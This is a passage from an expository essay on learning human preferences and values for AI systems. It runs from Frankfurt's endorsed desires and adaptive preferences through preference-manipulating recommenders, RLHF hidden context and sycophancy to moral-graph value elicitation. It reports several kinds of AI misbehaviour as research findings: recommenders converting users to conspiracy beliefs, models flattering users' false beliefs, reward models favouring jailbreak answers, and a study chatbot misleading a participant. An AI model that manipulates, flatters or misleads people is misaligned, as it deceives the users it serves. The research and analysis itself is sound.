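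Frankfurt contrasted an unwilling addict, who hates his craving and loses the struggle against it, with a willing addict, who is glad to have it. Both take the drug, so records of what they take could be identical. Likewise, a feed that records only how long people scroll can't distinguish Hana from a neighbour who scrolls for an hour and thinks the time well spent.

Lewis used the same structure when he proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that second-order desires are only more desires, so it is unclear why they should represent the whole person. Frankfurt replied that someone can commit herself decisively to a desire, and then has no need to ask about her third-order or higher desires. Even so, the desire she commits to may not be the one she should act on. A student who believes she should always be working might resent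 her wish to see her friends, and a machine that always followed her second-order desires would help her drop those friends.

### Deleted apps and longer records

A defender of revealed preference can reply that Hana makes choices other than scrolling. She may delete the app, pay for software that blocks it, or ask for a reminder to take a break. A learner that included these choices might infer which want she endorses.

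Kleinberg and colleagues' model supports this reply to some extent. The reflective part decides whether to open the app, so longer sessions combined with fewer visits are a warning sign. Break reminders also provide evidence, because a reminder makes little difference if Hana is still enjoying the posts, but gives the reflective part a chance to make her leave if only the impulsive part is keeping her there. A company could also watch whether more people turn on reminders as it makes its feed more engaging.

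Asking users how much they want to read could also help. If Hana says she wants to read five posts a night and she reads nine, the model attributes the other four to moreishness. Since *p*/(1 − *p*) is 4, *p* must be 0.8. Companies can use a few such answers to interpret a lot of behaviour, though the answers themselves are stated preferences.

The longer record still has to be interpreted. Suppose Hana deletes the app on Sunday and reinstalls it on Wednesday. The deletion may express her considered judgment and the reinstallation a lapse. Or she may have deleted it in a fit of guilt after reading an article about screen time, then calmly decided that she missed her friends. The dates are consistent with both explanations. The choice between them depends on the model's assumption that the reflective part controls every decision to open the app and accurately predicts what will follow. If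 Hana wrongly believes each night that she will stop after one message, her frequent visits don't show that she benefits from them.

People also keep apps they would rather not have, because their employer or their child's school uses them. In such cases, keeping an app is poor evidence of endorsement. So a longer record can reveal some disowned wants, but only if the person can act on her disapproval and the learner knows which of her actions to trust.

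### Wants that shrink to fit

Hana disowns a want that her behaviour shows, but other people sincerely endorse wants they might never have had in better circumstances. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive. The fox's wants change without his noticing because he lacks options, whereas a person who deliberately trains herself to be content with little has some control over the change.

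If the fox no longer wants the grapes, a learner that aims to satisfy his preferences has no reason to get them for him. An observer could test whether he still wants them by bringing the grapes within reach and seeing whether he eats them. This test is harder to run on people, who may need years to discover what a new option offers.

Sen thought deprivation often works this way. He cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were a notably deprived group. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh that had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this before a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation.

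Frankfurt's test does not detect such cases, because a woman who has stopped wanting clean water may not wish she wanted something else. A longer record might not help either if her options never change. A machine that distributed public money according to what people asked for, or were willing to pay for, would give more to a village that was used to good services than to one that had learned not to expect them.

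But outsiders can be too quick to call a preference adaptive. Uma Narayan (2002) discusses veiled women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who complained of the veil's discomfort and the limits on their lives, but also valued the respect it brought them. Narayan argues that they were bargaining within constraints they fully understood. Treating their choice as the product of a damaged mind would be both disrespectful and bad inference, because people can choose the best available option without approving of the options they have.

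Elizabeth Barnes (2009) raises a related problem about disability. Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and others sometimes dismiss these reports as adaptation. But everyone adjusts their wants to their options. A man who gave up his childhood hope of playing professional football and now enjoys teaching has done this, and few would call his contentment a distortion. An observer who treats the disabled person's contentment differently must already assume that disability makes life worse.

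An observer who discounts some adapted wants but not others needs a standard of what is good for people that doesn't come from those wants. Nussbaum's proposed standard is a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health and the ability to plan one's own life. She partly answers the charge of disrespect by asking governments to secure opportunities without forcing anyone to use them. For example, a person with plenty of food may still choose to fast. A machine could do the same by bringing clean water to the village and letting people decide whether to use it. It would learn about the women's wants from their later choices, but its reason for offering the water would come from the list.

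### Learners that change the wants they measure

A feed can also help form people's wants. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment from 2023 that randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative.

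Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) likewise describes a seven-week experiment on X in which moving people to the chronological feed had no significant effect on polarisation or partisanship. These results could all be correct if an algorithm has effects that persist after it is turned off. Milli and colleagues suggest this could happen because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm shows them, and those accounts then appear in their chronological feeds.

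If a learner can change people's wants, changing them may be easier than satisfying them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this by extending the Markov decision process so that a person's reward function depends on her "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The learner's actions can alter that state.

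In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100. If the machine shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who rates them at +100. Suppose the machine scores each step by Bob's rating at the time, and doing nothing scores 0. After three steps of conspiracy theories, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a machine that plans at least that far ahead will convert him. The researchers argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning use this kind of score, because they count each click when it happens.

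Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this conversion. But if the machine first met Bob after he had become a conspiracy theorist, it would try to keep him one, even if he later changed his mind. The same rule can also push people away from their original preferences. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate being one. A machine that scored everything by his original ambition would urge him to become a poet and keep him one while he suffered.

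Planning only one step ahead is no solution either. It would save Bob, because the machine would see the first −100 and stop. But a machine that short-sighted would also choose misleading headlines that win a click now and cost the reader's trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules for whose judgment should count:

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| **The person's at each moment** | The machine converts Bob because he will approve later |
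| **The person's at the end** | Any conversion succeeds if the person ends up approving |
| **The person's at the start** | The machine entrenches old preferences, or pushes Derek into poetry |
| **The judgments the person would have had without the machine** | The machine can't help the person improve on them, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| **The person's at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed** | The machine may be able to do almost nothing |
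| **The person's at the next step only** | The machine chooses misleading headlines |
| **One version of the person, chosen as correct** | Someone has to choose the version, and the machine may still push the person away from it |
| **Every version the person could become, each at least as satisfied as if the machine did nothing** | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |

These toy examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often. They also show that more data wouldn't remove the difficulty, because Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine already knows every reward function and how its actions would change them. Recording more in the state wouldn't help either. One extra bit was enough to represent Nora's promise, but even a complete record of Bob's cognitive state wouldn't determine which Bob should judge the result.

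The ratings alone can't show whether it is acceptable to influence someone's preferences. Suppose a child rates piano practice at −100 but would rate it at +100 after lessons. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the lessons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either limit a machine to changes that nobody could object to, which may leave it little to do, or make difficult judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

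Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take the second course. They argue that people construct preferences partly by interacting with their surroundings, so a machine that people use regularly will inevitably influence those preferences. They divide preferences into layers of immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. Their machine tries to improve the person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints. It should not put these layers in conflict, lead her somewhere she will later reject, change her preferences too much or too fast, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

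To limit the machine's influence, Kanwal and Tran compare her expected preferences under its policy with those under a baseline policy. They measure the distance between the two at each step, cap that distance, and require the total over all steps to stay within a budget, *B*.

The constraints work better together than separately. Requiring later approval would not by itself protect Bob, since he approves of conspiracy theories once he believes them. The constraint on factual beliefs would protect him, at least if the theories are false. But that constraint would not stop a machine from gradually making someone vain or contemptuous without telling her anything untrue. If her wants and values changed together and she was content with the result, only the limit on influence would prevent this.

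Kanwal and Tran sketch their proposal and have not tested it on people. They leave open how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, how large the budget *B* should be and what baseline to use. They acknowledge that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline where a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, as with the women who had stopped wanting clean water. For education, they suggest using a human tutor as the baseline instead. A Spanish course and a gambling app might change someone's wants by the same distance, so a designer who allows the course a larger budget has already judged that coming to love Spanish novels is better than coming to love slot machines.

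## Honesty in an assistant trained on comparisons

Hana's feed learns from what she does late at night, often against her own judgment. Chat assistants learn partly from raters, whom developers ask to read two answers and mark the better one. A rater's considered choice seems closer to what someone would endorse than an hour of scrolling does. But it records only which answer the rater preferred, and two people can prefer the same answer for different reasons.

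A pupil asks an assistant whether 17 × 6 is 102. Two raters, Asha and Ben, both prefer the answer "yes" to the answer "no", Asha because it is true and Ben because he thinks it polite to agree. The pupil then asks whether 17 × 8 is 126. It is 136, so Asha now prefers "no", but Ben still prefers "yes". Nobody could have predicted this difference from their first choices, which were identical.

A reward model trained on questions of the first kind has the same problem. Suppose it gives an answer some points for being true and some for agreeing with the user, and uses the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1. If raters choose the true, agreeing answer 88% of the time, the two kinds of points must add up to 2, but the data don't determine how to divide them:

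| Points for truth | Points for agreement | Chance of preferring the true answer when the user is right | Chance of preferring it when the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| **1** | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| **0** | 2 | 88% | 12% |

The designer can separate truth from agreement with the user only by including questions where the user is wrong. But Asha and Ben disagree on those questions, and the model has to combine their conflicting judgments into a single score.

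### How one score combines different raters

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning* for anything that affects a rater's judgment but is not given to the model, such as the rater's identity, her instructions or a lapse of attention. They write the utility of an answer *a* as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. Since the model never sees z, it can learn from the data only how often raters prefer one answer to another, averaged over every value of z.

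They prove that the learned scores then rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, provided the data are unlimited and cover all pairs equally. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other answers. This is because, as with Ines's careers, the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, and a higher score always means more predicted wins.

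An example from one of their proofs shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the options are three replies to the pupil's mistake. A blunt correction has a value of 10 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest. A gentle hint has a value of 3 for most raters, but only 1 for a quarter of those who give the correction 0. Changing the subject has a value of 2 for everyone.

| Reply | Average value to raters | Wins against the other two replies | Average share of wins |
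|---|---|---|---|
| **Blunt correction** | 6 | 60% against the hint, 60% against changing the subject | 60% |
| **Gentle hint** | 2.8 | 40% against the correction, 90% against changing the subject | 65% |
| **Changing the subject** | 2 | 40% against the correction, 10% against the hint | 25% |

Most raters prefer the correction to either alternative, and its average value is more than twice the hint's. The model still ranks the hint first because the hint beats the third reply so often, and each comparison counts as one win however much the rater cares.

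Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this gives raters a reason to lie. If everyone who wanted the correction marked changing the subject above the hint, the hint's average would fall to 35%, the average for changing the subject would rise to 55%, and the correction would come first. Training an assistant to be honest could therefore reward raters for misreporting their preferences.

A better method of fitting the comparisons would not solve the whole problem. Suppose agreeing with the pupil is worth 0 to everyone, while correcting him is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the others, for an average of 1. If the correction is instead worth 1 to half of them and −3 to the others, the average is −1. The comparisons split 50:50 in both cases, so no algorithm that uses only comparisons can determine which reply is worth more on average. The learned ranking does match the average values if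 hidden context adds the same sort of random noise to every answer, but a liking for agreement doesn't meet that condition because it always favours the reply that agrees.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on a public dataset from Anthropic. Some of its raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and others the less harmful one. The researchers tested the models on 187 "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time. One trained only on the harmlessness data did so 4% of the time, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. One trained on both preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. In the original data, the raters' instruction could be inferred from the type of question, so the researchers had a language model relabel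 a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a reward model can't tell which instruction raters followed, but not how often this problem arises in practice.

Their remedy is to learn a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. Answers that divide the raters should get a wide range. Judging answers by the bottom of the range cut the 25% to 13% in the better of two versions, with little loss in judging helpfulness. But a wide range shows that something is hidden without identifying it, and the range could be narrow for the pupil's first question because Asha and Ben chose the same answer.

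*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that working conditions may also bias many raters in the same way. If long shifts make them all tend to choose the answer that sounds more agreeable, they will agree with one another, and quality checks that look for disagreement will miss the bias.

### How training magnifies a taste for agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, even after accounting for how truthful the answers were. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how an assistant acquires such a preference and how it then grows stronger.

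In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the training pressure, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Say a model initially agrees with the pupil's mistake 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above every correction. With a pressure of 1, the trained model agrees 54% of the time, and with a pressure of 2, 76%. If the corrections scored one point higher instead, the same training would reduce agreement to 14% and then to about 5%, because training makes whichever answers the reward model favours more likely.

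That tilt comes from comparisons between agreeing answers and corrections. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, and average over the pairs. A positive average means that light training will make the model more sycophantic, at least if the reward model can fit the raters' choices. The average can be negative even when raters usually prefer the agreeing answer. Suppose they prefer it 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the error is dangerous. The average is then about −0.11, so the reward favours correction.

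Shapira and colleagues also measured how often publicly available reward models favor agreement with a mistaken user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less often on the others.

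So the reward favoured the truth on most of the questions, which is better than we would expect if it simply favoured flattery. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly argues that the result ties sycophancy to bias in the data but does not show that training on human feedback always increases it. It also warns against treating politeness as sycophancy, since an assistant can be polite without endorsing a false premise. The gentle hint is an example, if it leads the pupil to 136.

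Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. They derive the smallest change to the trained model that stops sycophancy from increasing, but do not test whether it preserves the other benefits of training. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard to build because people often only imply what they believe. Someone also has to establish which beliefs are false, since the comparisons don't provide that information. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the question rates the answers, since that person may hold the same false belief.

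### Which acts are honest

Even perfectly accurate labels for truth would not measure honesty. An assistant that repeats an error it has no reason to doubt is wrong but not dishonest. A salesman who says a car has had only one owner, without mentioning that the owner was a taxi firm, is dishonest even though what he says is true.

Honesty is a thick concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* describes applying such a concept as seeming to involve both evaluation and non-evaluative description. If the two could be separated, so that "dishonest" meant "intended to mislead, and bad for that reason", a machine could learn the descriptive half and leave the evaluation to people.

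In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell argued that there may be no descriptive half to learn. Suppose an outsider can describe everything people do but has no idea why they care about honesty. He hears them call the salesman who misleads with true statements dishonest, but not the poker player who bluffs, the actor who lies on stage or the friend who plans a surprise party. If he decides that dishonesty means saying false things, he will classify the actor as dishonest but not the salesman. If he decides that it means intending to mislead, he will get those two cases right but misclassify the poker player. He can keep adding exceptions, but perhaps the dishonest acts have nothing in common that he could describe without seeing what is wrong with them. In that case he could not classify the next act.

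Bernard Williams argued along similar lines in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), but he thought a perceptive observer could learn to apply a community's thick concepts without holding its values, as long as the observer could imagine how things look to people who do. This condition is easier for a machine to meet, since it would only have to understand why people care about honesty, without caring about it itself.

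Philosophers use "shapelessness" for the claim that such acts have no descriptive feature in common. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against it in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with the major part that descriptive information plays in moral judgment. Someone who learns that an act broke a promise may judge it wrong, then judge it right on learning that it saved a life, then return to her first judgment on learning that many more people died as a result. They also argue that people have finite minds and learn words like "cruel" from a limited number of examples, yet apply them to new cases. If the examples had no pattern in common, people would have nothing to learn from them.

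A defender of McDowell can accept that a pattern exists but deny that neutral descriptions reveal it. A child who learns the word "cruel" already knows what it is like to be hurt, and this may be how she sees what the examples share. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) offers a limited defence of shapelessness against Jackson and his co-authors, but Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that general factors unrelated to evaluation can explain why evaluative terms seem shapeless. If so, "honest" may pose the same kind of difficulty as "furniture", which people also apply to new objects without being able to define it.

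Language models seem to support the case for a pattern. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that they often use evaluative adjectives appropriately, and suggest that by imitating human writing they may come to approximate many evaluative concepts. If a classifier sorted unfamiliar acts into honest and dishonest much as people do, that would show that a finite machine can find a pattern. It would not show that the pattern is descriptive, because the people who wrote the training text cared about honesty and chose words such as "confessed" and "weaselled", which gave the classifier help that McDowell's outsider did not have. A better test would be to train a classifier on neutral descriptions alone and then try it on kinds of act that were not in its training data. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), too, whether a machine could compute problems stated in thick terms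 depends on whether description and evaluation can be separated.

An assistant's designer could accept any pattern of honest behaviour that the machine can learn. But the machine has to learn the pattern from examples of honesty, and a rater who marks one answer as better may be choosing it for its politeness.

### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that "preference" is itself a thin concept, because it covers how options rank but not why. In their three-stage model of decisions, discussed earlier in the example of Ines's careers, a person evaluates the options by each of her values, commensurates these evaluations (weighs them against each other as far as she can) and then decides.

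The evaluations depend on more than surface features. To judge whether an answer is helpful, for example, someone has to estimate what the pupil is trying to do and whether the answer brings him closer to it.

Asha and Ben may evaluate the answers identically, since both can see that 136 is correct and that agreeing with the pupil would be more pleasant for him. They differ in the second stage, when they weigh truth against politeness. They didn't have to weigh the two on the first question, because both values favoured the same answer. Ben might also weigh them differently if the user had miscalculated a dose of medicine, and want a blunt correction. A utility function with fixed weights for truth and politeness would misrepresent his preferences in one case or the other.

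A large reward model may already represent truth and politeness separately, and could learn when each matters, but it would not learn how to weigh them from questions where the truthful answer is also the polite one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may reveal too little about people's evaluative concepts, so they suggest taking approximate versions from language models and building them into a more structured model of human thinking. They offer the three stages as a description of how people decide, not as a design for AI systems, and acknowledge that people often skip stages out of habit.

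### What alignment papers mean by values

Most alignment research has not tried to separate values from preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that 79% neither defined nor described values. Of the 94 papers, 82% used preferences in place of values, while 9% based values on principles.

The review's selection method probably raised the share of papers that relied on preferences. The review started from four influential papers, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. It then kept the 94 that treated values as a central concern. Researchers who approach values in another way had less reason to cite the original four. The review also doesn't cover anything published after 2024.

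Two readers classified each paper. They agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles, but 75% of the time on whether it defined values, so the 79% figure is less reliable than the 82% figure.

Smart and colleagues also report that 66% of the papers described values thinly and 3% thickly. This is much weaker evidence, because the readers agreed on that question only 52.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.24, and Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, was 0.07. The review also uses "thick" in a sense closer to its meaning in anthropology, for accounts that place values in a particular society. A paper about honesty could therefore count as thin even though honesty is a thick concept.

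"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", one of the original four papers, reports that the training aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a specific group, mostly the project's labellers and researchers, and not with "human values" more broadly.

### Written principles

Developers can also write down what they want. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers using written principles, and its judgments replace some of the human raters'. Shapira and colleagues think their results support such methods, since feedback based on explicit rules need not reflect the raters' preference for answers that agree with them. Smart and colleagues are more sceptical. They report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for its archives based on the company's claim that Constitutional AI is aligned with human values,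 although nobody had independently evaluated the approach.

Written principles remove one kind of hidden context, because the developer knows which principle the model applied in each comparison. But a principle such as "choose the more honest answer" works only if the model can already recognise which answer is more honest.

For their relabelling, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, instructions of this kind, adapted from Anthropic's guidance for human raters. They asked it which answer was more "helpful" and "honest", warned it against rewarding falsehoods, and added that the AI being judged should always be polite and friendly. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original human labels 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with their own raters. The instructions mentioned both honesty and politeness but included no rule for choosing between them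 when a pupil is wrong, and GPT-3.5 again gave its verdict as a single letter, A or B. A designer who wanted to know how Asha and Ben would choose could ask them for their reasons, as researchers do in projects built on moral graphs and thick models of value.

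## Asking people for their values and reasons

If a designer asked Asha and Ben what they value, both might say "honesty", and the designer would learn nothing. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to get more precise answers by asking people what they pay attention to when they choose. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone meeting an old friend may look for a restaurant that is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Being open is only a practical requirement, but the quiet counts towards a value because it allows a closeness that she cares about for its own sake.

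On this account, a value is a set of such criteria that someone uses together, and one word can cover several values. One person who values honesty attends to how strong her evidence is, another to how the listener might misunderstand him, and a third to whether her words feel true to herself.

### From a slogan to a values card

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the 6 January rioters used.

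A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good it protected, when she had lived by it, or whom she admired for doing so. The chatbot turned her answers into a "values card" with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to attend to. She could ask for changes before accepting the card. About 97% of participants ended up with one.

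In one published transcript, a participant began by calling abortion murder. When the chatbot asked about her own experience, she said she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was thinking mainly of herself. She said she now tries to consider how others would feel and looks to the Bible for guidance. The chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", with an instruction for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs.

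She accepted the card for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own faith. The chatbot replied that the card concerned her personal values and would not guide conversations with everyone. She said no. After the chatbot explained again, she said yes, "but only with fellow Christians", and it thanked her for submitting her value.

The card omits the condition that she stated three times. The chatbot's reassurance was also misleading, because the study pooled everyone's cards into one guide for a model that would serve everyone. The card also lists feelings of "loyalty and blessing", though she had mentioned neither. The software merged similar cards by showing participants an existing card when their new one closely matched it, which may explain the added feelings. In a later check, 95% of participants said the merged card represented them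 well.

In one transcript, the chatbot asked a woman whether consulting the Bible made her feel more aligned with her values, and she agreed in almost the same words. This exchange shows how the chatbot could steer people, but one transcript can't show how often it did.

### Judging which value is wiser

The cards alone don't determine which value a model should follow. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore asked participants which values were wiser in a given context. By their definition, a person considers one value wiser than another if she no longer needs the second once she has learned to choose by the first. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against something else that matters.

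GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. In one, a parent who wanted to instil discipline realises that she really wanted her child to achieve things, and that curiosity is a better route. Participants read three such stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

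The graph can leave two values unranked, with no arrow between them, just as Ines did not rank her two careers. For example, participants saw neither igniting a child's curiosity nor fostering a healthy family as wiser than the other, since each is important in its own way.

The researchers found the winning values with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them. An arrow adds more to a value's score when it comes from a high-scoring value. Suppose participants judge discipline wiser than strict rules, than bribes and than confiscating the computer, and judge curiosity wiser than discipline. Discipline then has three arrows pointing to it, and curiosity has one. In a simple version of the algorithm, each value starts with 0.15 and passes on 85% of its score to the value judged wiser. The three weakest values score 0.15 each, discipline scores 0.15 + 0.85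 × 0.45 = 0.53, and curiosity scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.53 = 0.60.

Curiosity wins even though nobody compared it directly with bribes. This is reasonable only if "wiser than" is transitive, meaning that if A is wiser than B and B is wiser than C, then A is wiser than C. Klingefjord and colleagues say this assumption needs more research. They found one small cycle in the graph, which is inconsistent with transitivity, and ignored the arrows in it.

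### What the participants thought of the graph

In the study, 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well. The study also reports 89% for fairness, but describes this figure in two ways. According to the main text, the researchers showed each participant her own value beside one that others considered wiser and one they considered less wise, and 89% agreed that their value's position was fair. According to an appendix, 89% of those whose value had lost endorsed the winning value over their own. These claims differ because a participant can accept that her value lost fairly and still think the winner is worse.

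Two comparison groups of 300 people used Polis, a website where participants vote on one another's comments. The interviewed group gave higher ratings on every question the researchers compared. But they had also spent about 15 minutes with an attentive chatbot, and may have given higher ratings because they felt listened to.

The researchers hoped that values from one situation would apply to others. When they showed participants a mixture of cards, participants judged a card wise for their chosen question 38.2% of the time if it came from an interview about that question, and 38.3% of the time if it came from an interview about another. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise. It could also mean that the cards are so vague that they fit a question about abortion as well as one about a homework dispute. The software had also already selected cards that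 resembled the participant's own, which would have reduced any difference between the two rates.

They also report that the graph can rank expert knowledge highly without anyone choosing the experts. A language model identified 60 interviews in which the participant had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in those interviews, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank scores as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Only about 13 of the 60 interviews (22%) produced that value, though, and the rest produced 19 different ones. One value's rise is weak evidence that the method finds expertise in general.

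The study didn't test whether a model trained on the graph behaves better, or whether users would prefer it. To demonstrate how the cards might guide a conversation, the researchers prompted GPT-4 to retrieve them while a researcher played the user. They acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story could sway participants. One way to find out would be to give half of them the reverse story, in which a parent devoted to curiosity learns the importance of discipline. If most people approved of that change too, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's skill as a writer.

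### Choices with written reasons

Other researchers still use choices but also ask people to explain them. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) draws on a 2020 survey on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them wrote a reason for at least one choice. Annotators had labelled the values in these reasons, and the researchers used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

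Inferring values from the points participants gave to policies required knowing which values each policy served. A value was linked to a policy if at least 20 of the written reasons for that policy mentioned the value. A participant's score for a value was the total number of points she gave to the policies linked to it.

This method could reveal very little about many people's values. All six policies were linked to cost-effectiveness, so it ranked first or tied for first for everyone, whatever they chose. The two most popular policies, in which the municipality takes the lead or residents act for themselves, were linked to all five values. If someone gave 60 points to one and 40 to the other, all five values tied at 100.

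Liscio and colleagues compared this with four other methods:

| Method | How it ranks a person's values |
|---|---|
| **Reasons only** | Counts how often her reasons mention each value |
| **Tie-breaking** | Starts from her points, and uses her reasons only to separate tied values |
| **Reasons over choices** | Removes a policy's link to a higher-ranked value if her reason for that policy mentions only a lower-ranked one |
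| **Reasons compared across policies** | Removes links when her reasons for two policies imply opposite rankings |

If the woman with the five-way tie wrote only that residents should decide for themselves, the tie-breaking method would put self-determination first.

The methods that favour reasons rely on a claim by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler that valuing something involves treating it as relevant when deliberating. So if someone's values guided her choice, they should appear in her explanation. But she may leave out a value because it seems too obvious to mention.

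Two evaluators then read some participants' points and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. A combination of the last three methods matched the evaluators' judgments about 2.6 times as often as choices alone did. This figure covers only the comparisons on which the evaluators agreed, which were just 45% of the 269 that both judged. Reasons alone did about as well as the combination, so the points seem to have added little.

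The choice of evaluators probably contributed to that result. They had read the written reasons, which gave an advantage to a method that used the same reasons. Nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right. In the lottery experiment, where choices beat written prompts, the test was how well each matched what people chose later. Each kind of evidence did better on the test that was more like it. Neither test establishes which ranking the person would endorse.

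Liscio and colleagues suggest resolving conflicts by going back to the people whose choices and reasons disagree most. They simulated this with the existing labels, and it worked no better than picking people at random.

Researchers can also test how well some of a person's statements predict others. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, gave language models 200 statements drawn from someone's answers to the World Values Survey and asked them to predict her other answers. GPT-4o, then one of the leading models, was right 63% of the time, compared with 55% without any information about her. A method that copied the majority answer of the most similar respondents was right 74% of the time. So a method can predict well what people say they value without an account of why they value it.

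### The case for thick models of value

The three researchers behind the moral graph also helped lead a broader project to align AI systems together with the companies, markets and governments that use them. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that neither preferences nor free text can carry information about values through all these institutions. For example, a user's wish for friendship becomes an engagement figure for the app, then a count of daily users for the company and finally revenue for its investors.

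They first object that a preference ranking mixes values with everything else that affects behaviour. If a man puts his career before his family, the ranking is the same whether he is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Economists have tried to remove the distortions, for example by excluding choices made under addiction. But the ranking doesn't show which conditions distort a choice, so someone has to decide.

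A ranking also omits reasons. One group might rank free speech above the moderation of harmful posts because it thinks open debate helps people find the truth, while another ranks them the other way because it thinks dignity and safety come first. The groups could argue about these reasons, and one might persuade the other. A machine that had only the two rankings could not distinguish this disagreement from a difference in taste.

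Edelman and colleagues have different objections to free text, such as the written principles in Constitutional AI. An instruction to be helpful could support giving a student the answers to a take-home exam, refusing, or explaining the ideas without the answers. People asked for principles also tend to offer political slogans. When a description of someone's values comes out of a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to distinguish what she would have said unprompted from suggestions she accepted. This last objection applies equally to the moral graph interviews, as the woman with the "Religious Adherence" card illustrates.

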